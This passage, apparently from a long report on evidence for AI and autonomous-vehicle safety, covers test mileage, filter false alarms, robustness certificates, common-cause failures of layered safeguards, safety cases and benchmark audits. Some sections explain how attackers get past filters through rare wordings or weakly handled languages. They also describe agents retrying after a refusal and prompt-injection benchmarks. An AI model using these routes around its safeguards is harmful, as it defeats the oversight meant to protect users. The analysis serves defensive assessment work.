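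In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to an engineers' mailing list, the safety researcher Koopman (2025) calls the RAND paper dated. Koopman argues that every software update or change in the surroundings may invalidate the miles driven before it, and that a company can pick a flattering human death rate for comparison because the rate varies with many factors. Strigini defended the paper in the same discussion, saying its conclusion is right for anyone whose only evidence is driving without accidents (quoted in Jones 2025, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*). The two positions are compatible, since even 275 million miles may be too few if updates and changed surroundings invalidate earlier miles.

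### What earlier evidence can add

Assessors usually have evidence about a car besides its mileage, such as a verified emergency-stop system. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) calculates how much driving is still needed given such evidence. Suppose an assessor is 90% confident before any road test that the car is 100 times safer than a human driver. For the other 10%, the method assumes the worst case, a car only slightly more dangerous than a human driver, because accident-free driving takes longest to rule that out. The assessor starts with odds of 9 to 1 and needs 19 to 1, which is 95% confidence. Reaching those odds takes 69 million miles without a death. An assessor who starts with only 10% confidence has odds of 1 to 9 and needs 476 million miles, far more than Kalra and Paddock's figure.

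The required test mileage is lower only because of the earlier evidence, so an assessor who overrates that evidence will stop testing too soon. If one death occurs, even the confident assessor would need 3.9 billion miles to claim a rate of about four deaths per billion miles.

The method can also estimate how much more driving is needed after the software updates Koopman describes. Suppose a car has driven 69 million miles without a death and then receives an update. If the assessor is 99% sure that the new version is no worse, another 19 million miles will support the same claim. If the assessor is only 80% sure, the new version needs about 170 million miles, more than twice what the old version needed.

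*Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako, 2025) applies worst-case reasoning of this kind to the chance that software will run without failure in future. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) studies a monitor that decides whether to overrule a self-driving car. If the monitor's records count failures without separating false alarms from misses, an assessor who tries to use them conservatively can still reach dangerously optimistic conclusions.

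### When one failure rate covers every condition

The 3/n rule also gives a single failure rate for all conditions together, which can hide much worse performance in some of them. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026) show this in *CUBICS* with a detector that looks for people in images from car cameras. It found 65% of the 24,650 people in the test images, a figure with almost no statistical uncertainty because there were so many cases. It also found 65% in clear daytime scenes, but 58% in rain at night and only 5 out of 22 people in fog at dawn or dusk. With 22 cases, the true detection rate in fog could be anywhere from about 8% to 45%, but even 45% is well below the overall rate.

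Like Dong and colleagues, Herd and colleagues weight separate estimates by how often each combination of conditions occurs. The average is again 65%, but its uncertainty is about 21 times as large on their scale. Some of the estimates come from very few cases, and the frequency of each condition is also uncertain. For fog at dawn or dusk, the researchers suggest collecting more data or keeping the car off the road.

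The chatbot's 3,000 prompts have the same problem. If 30 of them are in Swahili, a perfect result supports a bound on the failure rate of 1 in 1,000 for the whole mixture but only about 1 in 10 for Swahili, so Swahili speakers would learn very little from the published figure.

### Rare cases and false alarms

A detector that misses almost nothing can still be hard to use if what it detects is rare. Suppose a chatbot receives 10 million requests and 100 of them are harmful. A filter with 99% recall and a 1% false-positive rate catches 99 of the harmful requests, but it also flags 99,999 of the 9,999,900 harmless ones. Only about one in 1,000 flagged requests is harmful.

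Checking the alarms at one a minute would take nearly 1,700 hours, a full working day for more than 200 reviewers. Each would see a harmful request about once every two days and dismiss around 1,000 harmless ones in between. People are bad at spotting targets this rare. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked volunteers to look for tools among other objects, much as baggage screeners look for weapons. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in 100 did. Reading requests is a different task, but if reviewers also missed 30%, the filter and the reviewers together would stop 69 of the 100 harmful requests, even though the filter's recall would still be 99%.

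The operator could instead let the filter block requests without review. The filter would then block all 99 harmful requests it catches, but also 100,000 harmless ones. Complaints about those refusals would give the operator a reason to raise the threshold, which would lower recall.

For half the alarms to be real, the false-positive rate would have to be about 1 in 100,000. Showing that by the 3/n rule would take 300,000 harmless test requests without one false alarm. A test with 900 harmless requests, like the invented one for the chatbot filter earlier, could not rule out a rate of 1 in 300 even if it produced no false alarms, and that rate would mean 33,000 false alarms here.

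### What a robustness certificate proves

A robustness certificate is a mathematical guarantee that no change to an input, up to a stated size, can alter a classifier's answer. No practical number of separate tests could cover every such change. Certified accuracy is the share of test cases that the classifier gets right and that have such a guarantee.

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, worked out a method that scales to large neural networks. A program makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to each, classifies them all and returns the most common answer. The noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. If the winning answer has probability *p* on a noisy copy, no change smaller than R can alter the result:

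R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is 2.33 and R is about 1.16. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in each colour value.

The method works because changing the image shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies. If the shift is small compared with the noise, the old and new clouds mostly overlap, so the winning answer cannot lose many votes. In the worst case, a shift of size *d* lowers that answer's share of the votes from p to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ), which stays above one half as long as *d* is less than R.

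The number of tests also limits this guarantee, because the program has to estimate *p* by counting votes. If 1,000 noisy copies all receive the same answer, the 3/n rule gives a lower bound of 0.997 for *p* with 95% confidence, and R is 1.37. With 100,000 copies, R would rise only to 2.0.

These are small distances. A typical test image, 224 pixels square, has about 150,000 colour values, each between 0 and 1. An attacker limited to a radius of 1.16 could change all of them by 0.003, which is less than one step on the usual scale of 256 levels. A sticker that covered 10 by 10 pixels and changed their values by 0.5 would be at a distance of 8.7, outside the guarantee. Most effects of rain, a dirty lens or a different camera angle would also be outside it. The certificate also guarantees only that the answer stays the same, so a network that mistakes a pedestrian for a lamp post can have a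 valid certificate for that mistake. Certified accuracy excludes such mistakes, but only for test images whose correct labels are known, so the test images still have to match actual use.

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter reached a certified accuracy of 49% on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, for changes of up to 0.5. Three years later, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, reached 71% by cleaning the noisy copies with an image-generating model before classifying them. The other 29% of images had either a wrong answer or no guarantee against changes that a person would barely notice.

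Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, asks what guarantees are possible for AI agents, which send emails or move money by calling other software. Some rules allow an exact guarantee. For example, a program outside the model can total the day's transfers to each recipient and refuse any that would exceed a daily limit, whatever the model proposes. A rule against emailing personal data to strangers is harder to enforce because it relies on a classifier to detect personal data, and the classifier can make mistakes.

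For such a classifier, Ray derives a bound on the miss rate from a sample of known violations. The bound holds if violations in actual use resemble the sample, though sometimes the classifier can meet it only by blocking everything. If an attacker alters the text the classifier reads, violations no longer resemble the sample, and the bound needs an extra margin that depends on how large an alteration is possible. Ray also points out that an agent may try something else after a refusal, so error rates from recorded actions may not hold once the filter starts blocking.

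### Why a fixed test cannot bound an attacker

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, questioned whether work on tiny image changes was very relevant to security. They argued that papers proposing defences usually justified the work by citing attackers, but then tested pixel changes too small for people to see. Few real attackers have to keep their changes that small, since someone who wants a car to miss a stop sign, for example, can cover the sign or knock it over.

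Published defences have often proved weaker than first reported when researchers retested them against attackers who adapted to the defence. A fixed test set cannot rule this out because the 3/n rule bounds the average failure rate over cases like those in the test, and attackers do not choose cases at random. Suppose one wording in a million gets past a filter. A test of 3,000 random wordings has a 99.7% chance of missing it, but an attacker who finds it can get past the filter every time. A larger random test would tighten the bound on the average but still would not rule out this attack. An evaluator can have skilled people attack the system and report how long they tried, but the result applies only to attackers with similar skill, access and time.

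### Three safeguards with a shared weakness

Several safeguards together might reach a target that no single one reaches. Suppose a harmful request has to get past a filter on requests, the model's training to refuse, and a filter on answers, and each fails to stop 5% of harmful requests. If the failures are independent, 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 of harmful requests get through, or 1 in 8,000.

Now suppose 1% of harmful requests defeat all three safeguards, perhaps because they are in a language that none of the safeguards handles well. Each safeguard still misses 5% overall, so its score is unchanged, but about 1 harmful request in 100 now gets through, 80 times as many as before. This is a common-cause failure, in which one condition makes several safeguards fail together. A fourth safeguard with the same weakness would barely change the result, just as Pai's confirmation rule could not help with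 signs that the detector always missed. A mediocre safeguard that missed 20% of requests in every language would cut the rate to about 1 in 500.

A company can't tell from the three separate scores whether its safeguards fail independently or share a weakness, but it can find out by testing them together. If testers sent 3,000 harmful requests through all three safeguards, they would expect fewer than one to get through under independence and about 30 with the shared weakness. Even if none got through, they could claim only an upper bound of 1 in 1,000 on the failure rate. Supporting the figure of 1.25 in 10,000 would take 24,000 requests with none getting through.

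At the failure rates that aviation requires, testing components together would take too long to show whether they fail independently. Butler and Finelli consider three versions of a program, written by separate teams, whose outputs go to a vote. If each version fails once in 100,000 hours and the failures are independent, two will fail together about three times in 10 billion hours. Suppose two actually fail together once in 10 million hours. A test lasting 100 years would probably see no joint failure, and testers who took that as proof of independence would underestimate the system's failure rate by a factor of about 300.

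### Programs and models that make the same mistakes

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. They collected 27 versions written to the same specification and ran each on a million inputs. As Butler and Finelli recount, the versions failed on an average of 7 inputs in 10,000, and the results ruled out independence at the 99% confidence level. Knight and Leveson counted 1,255 inputs on which two or more versions failed, compared with about 170 expected if all the versions had failed independently at the average rate. Other researchers later confirmed the finding.

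Programmers tend to make similar mistakes, which accounts for part of the excess. Littlewood and Strigini describe another cause, which applies even if the teams have nothing in common. Some inputs are harder than others, so if one version fails on an input, the input is probably hard and another version is more likely to fail on it too. Let θ be the chance that a newly written version fails on a particular input. The chance that two versions both fail is the average of θ² over all inputs, which equals the square of the average of θ plus the variance of θ. The variance would be zero, and the calculation that assumes independence would be correct, only if every input were equally hard.

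Language models also share many of their mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of test questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Models with the same developer or architecture had more errors in common, but larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different developers. The study covered test questions and the screening of job applications, so it didn't measure how often two safety filters miss the same things. Its results still mean that a company using one language model to check another should not assume their errors are independent without measuring them.

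### The case for layers

Layers are still worth having. In the example with the shared weakness, three safeguards together let through one request in 100, while a single safeguard would let through one in 20. Littlewood and Strigini reached the same conclusion from the early experiments, in which several versions did better than one, but by much less than if they had failed independently.

In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) recommend layered defence as the main strategy for AI. Nobody can yet check a learned component thoroughly enough, so they would surround it with simpler guards, some of them conventional software that engineers can verify. The aim is to make the safety of the whole system depend as little as possible on the AI. They admit that this is difficult when the guard itself needs AI. For example, a guard that stops a car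 from hitting other vehicles has to recognise them, and it may miss the same ones as the system it guards.

If a guard is simple enough, the argument for safety need not assume that the guard and the AI agent fail independently. For example, a program that enforces a daily limit on transfers may be so short that assessors are 99% confident it has no faults. If the agent proposes a forbidden transfer once in 1,000 transactions, and there is a 1% chance that the guard is faulty, the probability that a forbidden transfer goes through is at most 1 in 100,000. This holds even if a faulty guard would fail on exactly the agent's mistakes, provided that the assessors' doubts about the two parts are unrelated. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) include such unequal pairs among the cases where evidence that a part is perfect is especially useful. That evidence has to come largely from proof and inspection,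 because any finite number of successful tests can miss a rare fault.

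## How safety cases argue from component evidence

The argument about the transfer guard leads from evidence about one simple part to a claim about the whole system, in steps a reader can check. A safety case does this for everything in a system that could cause harm. It starts with a top claim about the system and breaks that claim into subclaims, until each of the lowest is narrow enough for a test report, a proof or an inspection to support it directly.

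When a safety case breaks a claim into smaller ones, its writers have to explain why the larger claim follows from them. They also state the context that the argument covers, such as the roads, speeds and software version. A reviewer who finds a specific reason to doubt a claim or the reasoning that links claims records it as a defeater. The writers then have to answer the defeater or openly accept it as a remaining doubt.

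### Rebuilding a bad argument

"The detector has 98% recall, so the vehicle is safe" has one piece of evidence and a top claim, with no subclaims connecting them. The top claim also lacks a context and a safety target. A usable top claim might be "On rural roads in clear daylight, at up to 70 km/h, the car hits a pedestrian in at most 1 of every 1,000 encounters, and it brakes for no reason at most once in 100,000 km." All the figures are invented. The 98% recall would support only the first of seven subclaims under this claim.

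| Subclaim | Evidence that could support it | A possible defeater |
|---|---|---|
| The detector finds the pedestrian in 98% of test images | Benchmark results and a check of the labels | Some labels are wrong |
| The test images resemble the roads where people will drive the car | A survey of those roads | The images show nobody in work clothes |
| The detector loses a pedestrian for dangerously long in at most 1 of 2,500 encounters | Recordings of whole encounters | It misses the same few people in every image |
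| After a detection, the car fails to stop in time in at most 1 of 2,500 encounters | Track tests of the complete car | Some people step out too close to the car |
| All other faults together cause a collision in at most 1 of 5,000 encounters | Hazard analysis and tests of the other parts | The camera can freeze without warning |
| False detections make the car brake at most once in 100,000 km | Long drives with no pedestrians on the road | Roadside posters show life-size people |
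| The version in the car is the one the team tested | Software records and repeated tests after updates | The supplier has changed the lens |

The three collision allowances add up to 1 in 1,000. The seven subclaims restate the six links. Anyone who accepts the original one-line argument relies on something like all seven subclaims but has evidence for only one.

The fifth row depends on the claim that the list of faults is complete. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) call this kind of supporting claim a side-claim in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*. If a team argues hazard by hazard, for example, the side-claim is that it has found all the hazards and considered them both singly and in combination.

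### How AMLAS passes requirements down

In *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) describe AMLAS, a method they developed at the University of York for building the part of a safety case that covers a machine-learning component. They illustrate its six stages with a detector that finds stop signs in a car's camera images.

In the first stage, scoping, engineers work out what the car's safety requires of the detector. Like Pai, they start from an acceptable rate of missed signs, perhaps based on a careful human driver's, and work down to a requirement for single images. In the example, the detector must find a stop sign in 95% of the images taken within 80 metres of it. It must also report a nonexistent sign in fewer than 1% of images and place real signs within 1.2 metres of their true position. Paterson and colleagues do not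 give the intermediate figures, so readers cannot check the 95% as they can check Pai's 90%.

The second stage turns these requirements into a score that developers can test. The example sets a minimum of 0.90 for mean average precision, which combines recall, precision and accuracy of position. The detector must reach this score in rain, fog, glare and darkness, and on damaged or partly hidden signs. The team must also show that a detector with this score would meet the requirements from the first stage.

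The illustrative average precision of 0.90 would not pass that check. Average precision is the area under the precision-recall curve. A detector that never raises a false alarm but misses the sign in 10% of images scores 0.90, and the first stage allows misses in only 5%.

The third stage covers the data. If the images come from Germany and the car will drive in Britain, for instance, the team has to remove signs that British roads do not have. In the fourth stage, developers train several candidate models and choose one. In the fifth, testers verify the chosen model on data that the developers have not used. By design, these data contain more than the usual share of difficult cases, so the average score does not estimate performance on the road unless someone reweights it.

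Integration testing comes in the sixth stage, when the team installs the model on the car's own computer. That computer may store the model's numbers less precisely, which can make the model less accurate, so the team repeats the verification tests there to check that the detector still works. The team also plans how to monitor the model in use. System-level testing checks whether the car stops at the sign, but Paterson and colleagues place that testing outside AMLAS and leave it to other guidance. A completed AMLAS case therefore supports the claim that the component meets its requirements, and the wider safety case has to show that the whole car is safe.

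Paterson and colleagues describe a case in which the wider system mattered. When a hospital system for diagnosing prostate cancer was in use, a hazard emerged that its designers had not identified. The software could correctly classify a sample as cancerous, which would count as a success in a test of classification accuracy, but mark too little of the tissue on the map it showed.

### What a test result has to imply

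*Confidence Arguments for Evidence of Performance in Machine Learning* (Burton, Gauerhof and colleagues, 2019) identifies six points where an argument of this kind needs extra support. Two concern the system. The team has to show that its assumptions about the surroundings and the neighbouring parts are valid, and that the benchmark score it requires of the component is enough for the system to be safe. The other four concern the training process, the training data, the test data and the test results.

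Burton and colleagues treat the component's requirement as a contract. If the inputs satisfy certain assumptions, the component must keep a guarantee with a required probability. A test result supports the contract only if this implication holds:

score on the test sample > target score ⇒ P(guarantee kept, given the assumptions) > required probability

To defend a safety claim based on a component's benchmark score, a team has to show that the test sample can expose the faults that matter and that it represents the inputs in use. It also has to show that the score tracks real performance and that the result extends to the whole range of inputs, including those that cause failures for reasons nobody has thought of. The last requirement is the hardest, because nobody can deliberately collect examples of an unknown problem.

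A score that counts a detector's hits and misses may not reveal what the detector relies on. In one experiment, researchers trained a pedestrian detector and looked for internal features that responded to people's legs. In 383 street images from Munich, the ten features they listed were active for 80 to 85% of detected pedestrians. When the researchers covered the lower half of each person, that fell to between 5 and 25%. The detector had partly learned to look for legs, which suggests that it may have trouble with someone standing behind a pushchair. The experiment did not measure how many more pedestrians the detector missed when their legs were covered, so it gives a reason for further tests but not a failure rate.

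### SMIRK, a published safety case

Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022), in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, applied AMLAS to a complete example and published the software, the data and the safety case. SMIRK is an emergency-braking system for a car in a driving simulator. When the radar reports an object that the car will reach within four seconds, a neural network checks the camera image for a pedestrian. A second network rejects objects that look unlike the training images, so that the car does not brake for a traffic cone. The context is limited to a rural road in clear daylight, with a top speed of 70 km/h, no other traffic and at most one pedestrian.

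Testers who had not developed the model ran it on 208,884 simulated images. The table shows four of the requirements, with the limits Borg and colleagues used when reporting the results.

| Requirement | Limit | Detector alone | Detector and filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detections as a share of all images within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Missed pedestrians as a share of images within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
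| False detections per 100 images within 80 m | At most 0.1 | 0.21 | 0.015 |
| Runs of five images with two or more misses, within 80 m | At most 3% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The detector alone produced too many false detections. The filter solved that problem but increased misses within 50 metres from 165 to 2,927. Borg and colleagues conclude that the combination meets every requirement. However, their own specification requires 99% of five-image runs to have no more than one miss, so the limit on runs with more than one miss would be 1% instead of 3%. The detector would meet that stricter limit only without the filter.

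The first row is not recall, because it counts images with no pedestrian in them. From the published counts, recall within 80 metres was 99.9% for the detector alone and 98.0% with the filter, which is also the figure in the bad argument. The filter added 2,762 misses, all within 50 metres, and 2,546 of them were images of one figure, a male road worker. The training images included nobody like him, so the filter may have rejected him because of his work clothes. Most of the missed images of children were beyond 80 metres, where SMIRK does not have to work, though Borg and colleagues single out children as the most troublesome group.

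The design could make such misses more dangerous. Once the filter rejects an object, SMIRK keeps rejecting it whatever later images show, so one mistaken rejection could last for the rest of the encounter.

Borg and colleagues also tested the complete car in 25 simulated encounters with pedestrians. It braked at the first opportunity every time, including four times for the road worker, but still hit the pedestrian in two encounters. In one, a person ran towards the car from 20 metres ahead, and the car had barely slowed from 16 metres per second when it hit them. In the other, the person started 15 metres away and the car slowed from 11 metres per second to 3. Both count as passes because the system is only required to start braking when a collision is imminent. A better detector would not have prevented either collision. Even if the 25 encounters had been selected at random, the 3/n rule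 would still allow the car to fail to brake in up to about 12% of cases.

The 93% in the first requirement came from an example in the AMLAS guidance. Borg and colleagues checked that it was workable for SMIRK but did not derive it from an acceptable number of collisions. Their safety case therefore documents in great detail how the test results relate to the requirements, but much less fully how the requirements relate to harm. They warn that nobody should use SMIRK in a real vehicle.

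### Weighing evidence against the opposite claim

Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), in *Assurance 2.0*, proposed a stricter form of safety case. Each argument step should be deductive, meaning that the upper claim must be true if all the claims below it are. Writers have to search for defeaters, which are reasons the argument might be wrong, and record how they dealt with each one. They also have to judge whether each piece of evidence would be more likely if the claim were true than if it were false.

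Before weighing evidence, safety case writers separate what they measured from the useful claim they want to support. Bloomfield and Rushby illustrate the difference with the US Army Air Force's decision about where to add armour to its planes in the Second World War. The measurement, taken from planes that returned from combat, was 1.73 bullet holes per square foot in the fuselage and 1.11 in the engine. The statistician Abraham Wald recommended armouring the engine. Planes with badly damaged engines had not returned to be counted, so the higher figure for the fuselage did not support putting the armour there.

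The likelihood ratio measures how strongly evidence supports a claim. It is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. Suppose the claim is that a braking system misses at most 1% of pedestrians at night, and the alternative is that it misses 5%. As evidence, the developers offer a recall of 98% on daytime images. Most well-made detectors would achieve that however well they perform at night, so the probability of this result might be 0.95 if the claim is true and 0.85 if it is false. The ratio is then about 1.1, and an assessor who was 50% confident in the claim would become only 53% confident.

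Now suppose the team runs 100 independent night-time encounters without a miss. At a miss rate of 1%, the probability of that result is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 0.37. At 5%, it is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 0.006. The ratio is 62, which would raise the same assessor's confidence in the claim to 98%. Even if the claim is true, the night-time result is less likely than the earlier one, but it is much stronger evidence because it would be very unlikely if the claim were false.

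The answer depends heavily on the alternative. If the alternative is a system that misses 2% of pedestrians, the probability of 100 encounters without a miss is 0.13. The ratio then falls to 2.8, and the assessor's confidence falls to 73%. A team can therefore make ordinary evidence look strong by comparing its claim only with a very poor system.

Bloomfield and Rushby mostly recommend rough judgments such as "low" or "high" instead of exact probabilities, because the benefit comes from having to consider the opposite claim. In one of their examples, a team relies on a program that marks test results, citing as evidence that it worked well on the previous version of the system. The requirements have since changed slightly. Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that the evidence is worth nothing without further information, because it does not show how the program handles the changed requirements.

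Strong evidence for each subclaim can still leave considerable doubt about the top claim. If the top claim depends on six subclaims and an assessor is 95% confident in each, the chance that at least one is false could be as high as 30%. *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) proposes a method for calculating confidence from the way the claims are broken down. Bloomfield and Rushby report that Graydon and Holloway examined 12 earlier methods and found that every one could give implausible results on slightly altered versions of its inventors' own examples.

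*How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes a simpler measure, which counts the defeaters that the writers have resolved. A score of 8|10 means that they have resolved eight out of ten. It does not show how serious the other two are, or how many defeaters nobody has thought of. Assurance 2.0 itself has few users so far. According to *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), at most two of the 19 practitioners in one study named it as a way to gain confidence.

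### What reviewers found in real safety cases

In *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments* (2006), Greenwell, Knight and colleagues describe how two of them searched three published safety cases for bad reasoning. The two found 29 fallacies in nine pages of diagrams arguing for a smaller vertical distance between aircraft over Europe, 14 in a shorter argument for the safety of European airspace as a whole, and 2 in a case for storing radioactive waste in Swiss clay. The team used these results and earlier lists by philosophers to compile a catalogue of 33 fallacies for reviewers to look for.

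One fault is fallacious composition, which means inferring a property of a system from the properties of its parts without considering how the parts interact. The argument for European airspace covered each region but left out what happens when a controller in one region hands an aircraft over to a controller in the next. "The detector has 98% recall, so the vehicle is safe" has the same fault. More often, the evidence did not support the claim. The first case gave four reasons why a training course for flight crews was valid, but three were only that someone had specified parts of the course.

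These counts are rough. In the first case, the two reviewers agreed on only 4 of the 29 fallacies, partly because one stopped marking a recurring mistake. Neither was an expert in the subject, and both airspace cases were preliminary. Greenwell and colleagues judged the arguments, and a system with a badly argued safety case may still be safe.

A Nimrod, a British military aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), found that the aircraft's safety case, completed the year before, had missed the danger and that careful work on it could have prevented the deaths. Many of those responsible had assumed that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown for some 30 years, and had treated the safety case as paperwork to confirm this.

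In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), Leveson argues that the safety case method itself invites confirmation bias, the tendency to notice and accept evidence for what one already believes. People whose task is to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is. She recommends that they try instead to show that it is unsafe, as hazard analysts do. She also points out that most writing on safety cases explains how to prepare them or gives opinions, and that there is little evidence on whether they work.

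Defenders of safety cases accept that confirmation bias is a risk. Bloomfield and Rushby call it a natural concern, since the writers are building a case for the system. Outside reviewers help, but they are usually involved only occasionally and late. Assurance 2.0 is meant to counter the bias throughout the work by requiring writers to consider the opposite of each claim and look for defeaters. They can also write a countercase, a full argument that the system is unsafe, which is close to what Leveson asks for. Haddon-Cave also wanted to reform safety cases rather than abolish them, and proposed renaming them "risk cases" to direct attention to what could go wrong.

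These replies show that a safety case need not be one-sided, but they do not address Leveson's point about evidence, because a team can write a weak countercase as easily as a weak case. A fair test would compare the hazards that similar teams find with and without these methods.

### Safe AI or safe use of AI

Leveson and her critics agree that engineers should assess the whole system, but there is no such agreement about AI. In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) observe that as AI makes up more of a system, attention shifts from "safe use of AI" to "safe AI", and argue that it should shift the other way. A self-driving car contains enough conventional engineering for its makers to surround the neural networks with guards. When a product is little more than a wrapper around a language model, people tend to expect the safeguards to be inside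 the model. Bloomfield and Rushby think relying on those safeguards gives little credible assurance, because training leaves a huge number of rare defects in the model.

They therefore want regulators to focus on the deployed system and how it is used. Model developers would share their safety evidence with application builders and give them a way to connect outside checks. Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that safety should be assessed outside the model, for the reason their phishing example illustrates.

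Developers of general-purpose models answer that they cannot write a hazard analysis for every use because they cannot foresee every use. This is true, but it is a better reason to divide the analysis between developers and application builders than to leave the system out of it. Under a contract like Burton and colleagues', the developer would state what the model guarantees and under which assumptions. Each builder would then show that the assumptions hold in its application and that the guarantees are enough. This is hardest for general assistants that use a computer much as a person would. Bloomfield and Rushby concede that even specifying correct behaviour for these assistants is hard, let alone checking it.

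The developers' other answer is that some harms depend mainly on the model. Bloomfield and Rushby themselves note that harm can come from what an AI system is able to do, such as help someone make a biological weapon, rather than from any failure. When anyone can download a model, the developer controls no surrounding system, and users can remove any outside filter. In this case, a test of the model can support much more of the safety argument. If skilled testers with good tools cannot get dangerous help from the model, that is evidence about many possible applications at once.

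Such a result is evidence of a limit on what people can do with the model only as long as users are no better at drawing out its abilities than the testers were. That may change if someone later retrains the model or connects it to better tools. A hospital also can't use the result to estimate how often the same model will give a patient the wrong dose, because that depends on the questions patients ask, the records the model can see and whether a pharmacist checks the answer.

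## Audits of what safety benchmarks measure

A benchmark result can support a safety case only if the benchmark measures something the case depends on. Researchers have begun to check this by auditing benchmarks. Some read hundreds of benchmark papers and record how the makers chose and scored their test cases. Others run the same models on several benchmarks and compare the results.

### Construct validity

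Psychologists developed the idea of construct validity for traits such as personality, which cannot be observed directly. The same is true of an AI system's "harmlessness". *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) defines construct validity as the degree to which a score provides evidence for claims about the property of interest. A benchmark can therefore be valid for one claim and not for another. Its makers can support a claim by showing that the test cases cover the important parts of the property and resemble real use. They can also show that the scores correlate with scores on other tests of the same property (convergent validity) but not with scores on tests of different properties (discriminant validity).

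Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from six leading conferences. About 78% of the papers defined what they were measuring, but the reviewers judged nearly half of those definitions contested. Only 53% gave any evidence that the benchmark measured the intended property, and 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. Many reused existing material, which can limit what a score means. For example, a mathematics exam that forbids calculators uses numbers that are easy to work with, so a good result does not predict how a model will handle large numbers.

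These percentages are approximate. When two reviewers read the same paper, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Only about 8% of the benchmarks dealt with alignment, so the review is more about language-model benchmarks in general than about safety benchmarks.

### Safety scores that track general ability

In an earlier audit, *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) examined whether a model's scores on safety benchmarks mostly reflect how capable it is. They gave each of 26 chat models a capability score that combined its results on 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning. They weighted the tests so that this score captured as much of the variation between models as possible, and it accounted for 71%. They then calculated the rank correlation between the capability score and the score on each safety benchmark. A rank correlation is 1 if two scores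 put the models in the same order, 0 if the orders are unrelated and −1 if one order is the reverse of the other.

Many of the correlations with capability were high. On MT-Bench, where a language model grades chatbot answers for how well they match human preferences, the correlation was 0.79, higher than the average correlation of 0.68 among the capability tests themselves. A company could therefore improve its MT-Bench score just by training a larger model and then present the improvement as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call safetywashing.

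Their objection applies more to claims of progress than to claims of safety. A customer has no reason to care whether a model makes fewer dangerous mistakes because of safety research or greater capability. But as Ren and colleagues point out, a more capable model can also do more harm if someone misuses it, and a score that simply rises with capability would not reflect that risk. A low correlation with capability doesn't show that a benchmark is good either, since a benchmark that produced random numbers would also have one.

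Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, including BBQ, a test of social bias. One BBQ question describes a man and a woman who often go to the gym together and asks which of them is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell from the passage. A biased model might choose the man, but so might a model that reasons badly. The models' ranking by BBQ accuracy was closer to their rankings on reasoning tests than to their rankings on other bias tests. BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that companies report for a new model, and better reasoning alone could improve it.

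The same method supported other benchmarks. Scores on OR-Bench, which measures how often models refuse harmless requests, agreed much more closely with scores on similar tests than with those on any test of ability.

### A high score for always answering "unsafe"

The choice of metric can also make a score misleading. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) audited four benchmarks for AI agents using up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025. In one of them, R-Judge, a model reads records of what agents did and labels each record safe or unsafe. The main score is F1.

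Suppose a program answers "unsafe" every time, without reading anything. It catches every unsafe record, so its recall is 1. If a share π of the records is unsafe, then π of its answers are right, so its precision is π. Its score is:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2π / (1 + π)

In R-Judge, 301 of the 571 records are unsafe, so π is 0.527 and the program scores 0.690. Wang and colleagues had usable R-Judge results for 21 models. Five of them scored below the program, between 0.30 and 0.57, although all five could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some extent. OpenAI's o3-mini correctly labeled 97% of the safe records as safe, more than any other model, but it scored 0.702, just above the program, because it missed too many unsafe records.

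Because F1 depends on the mix of cases, the program would score 0.95 if 90% of the records were unsafe. Balanced accuracy is the average of two shares, the safe records labeled correctly and the unsafe records labeled correctly, so the program would score 0.5 whatever the mix. The difference matters in practice because a monitor that flagged everything would stop an agent from doing any work.

### Tests that rank the same models differently

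The other three benchmarks test how a model behaves as an agent. In InjecAgent and AgentDojo, someone has planted instructions in the material the agent reads, such as an email, and a safe agent ignores them. In AgentHarm, the user asks for help with a harmful task that takes several steps. Eighteen models completed every benchmark except AgentDojo, which only five completed. The table shows four of the 18, with their ranks in brackets.

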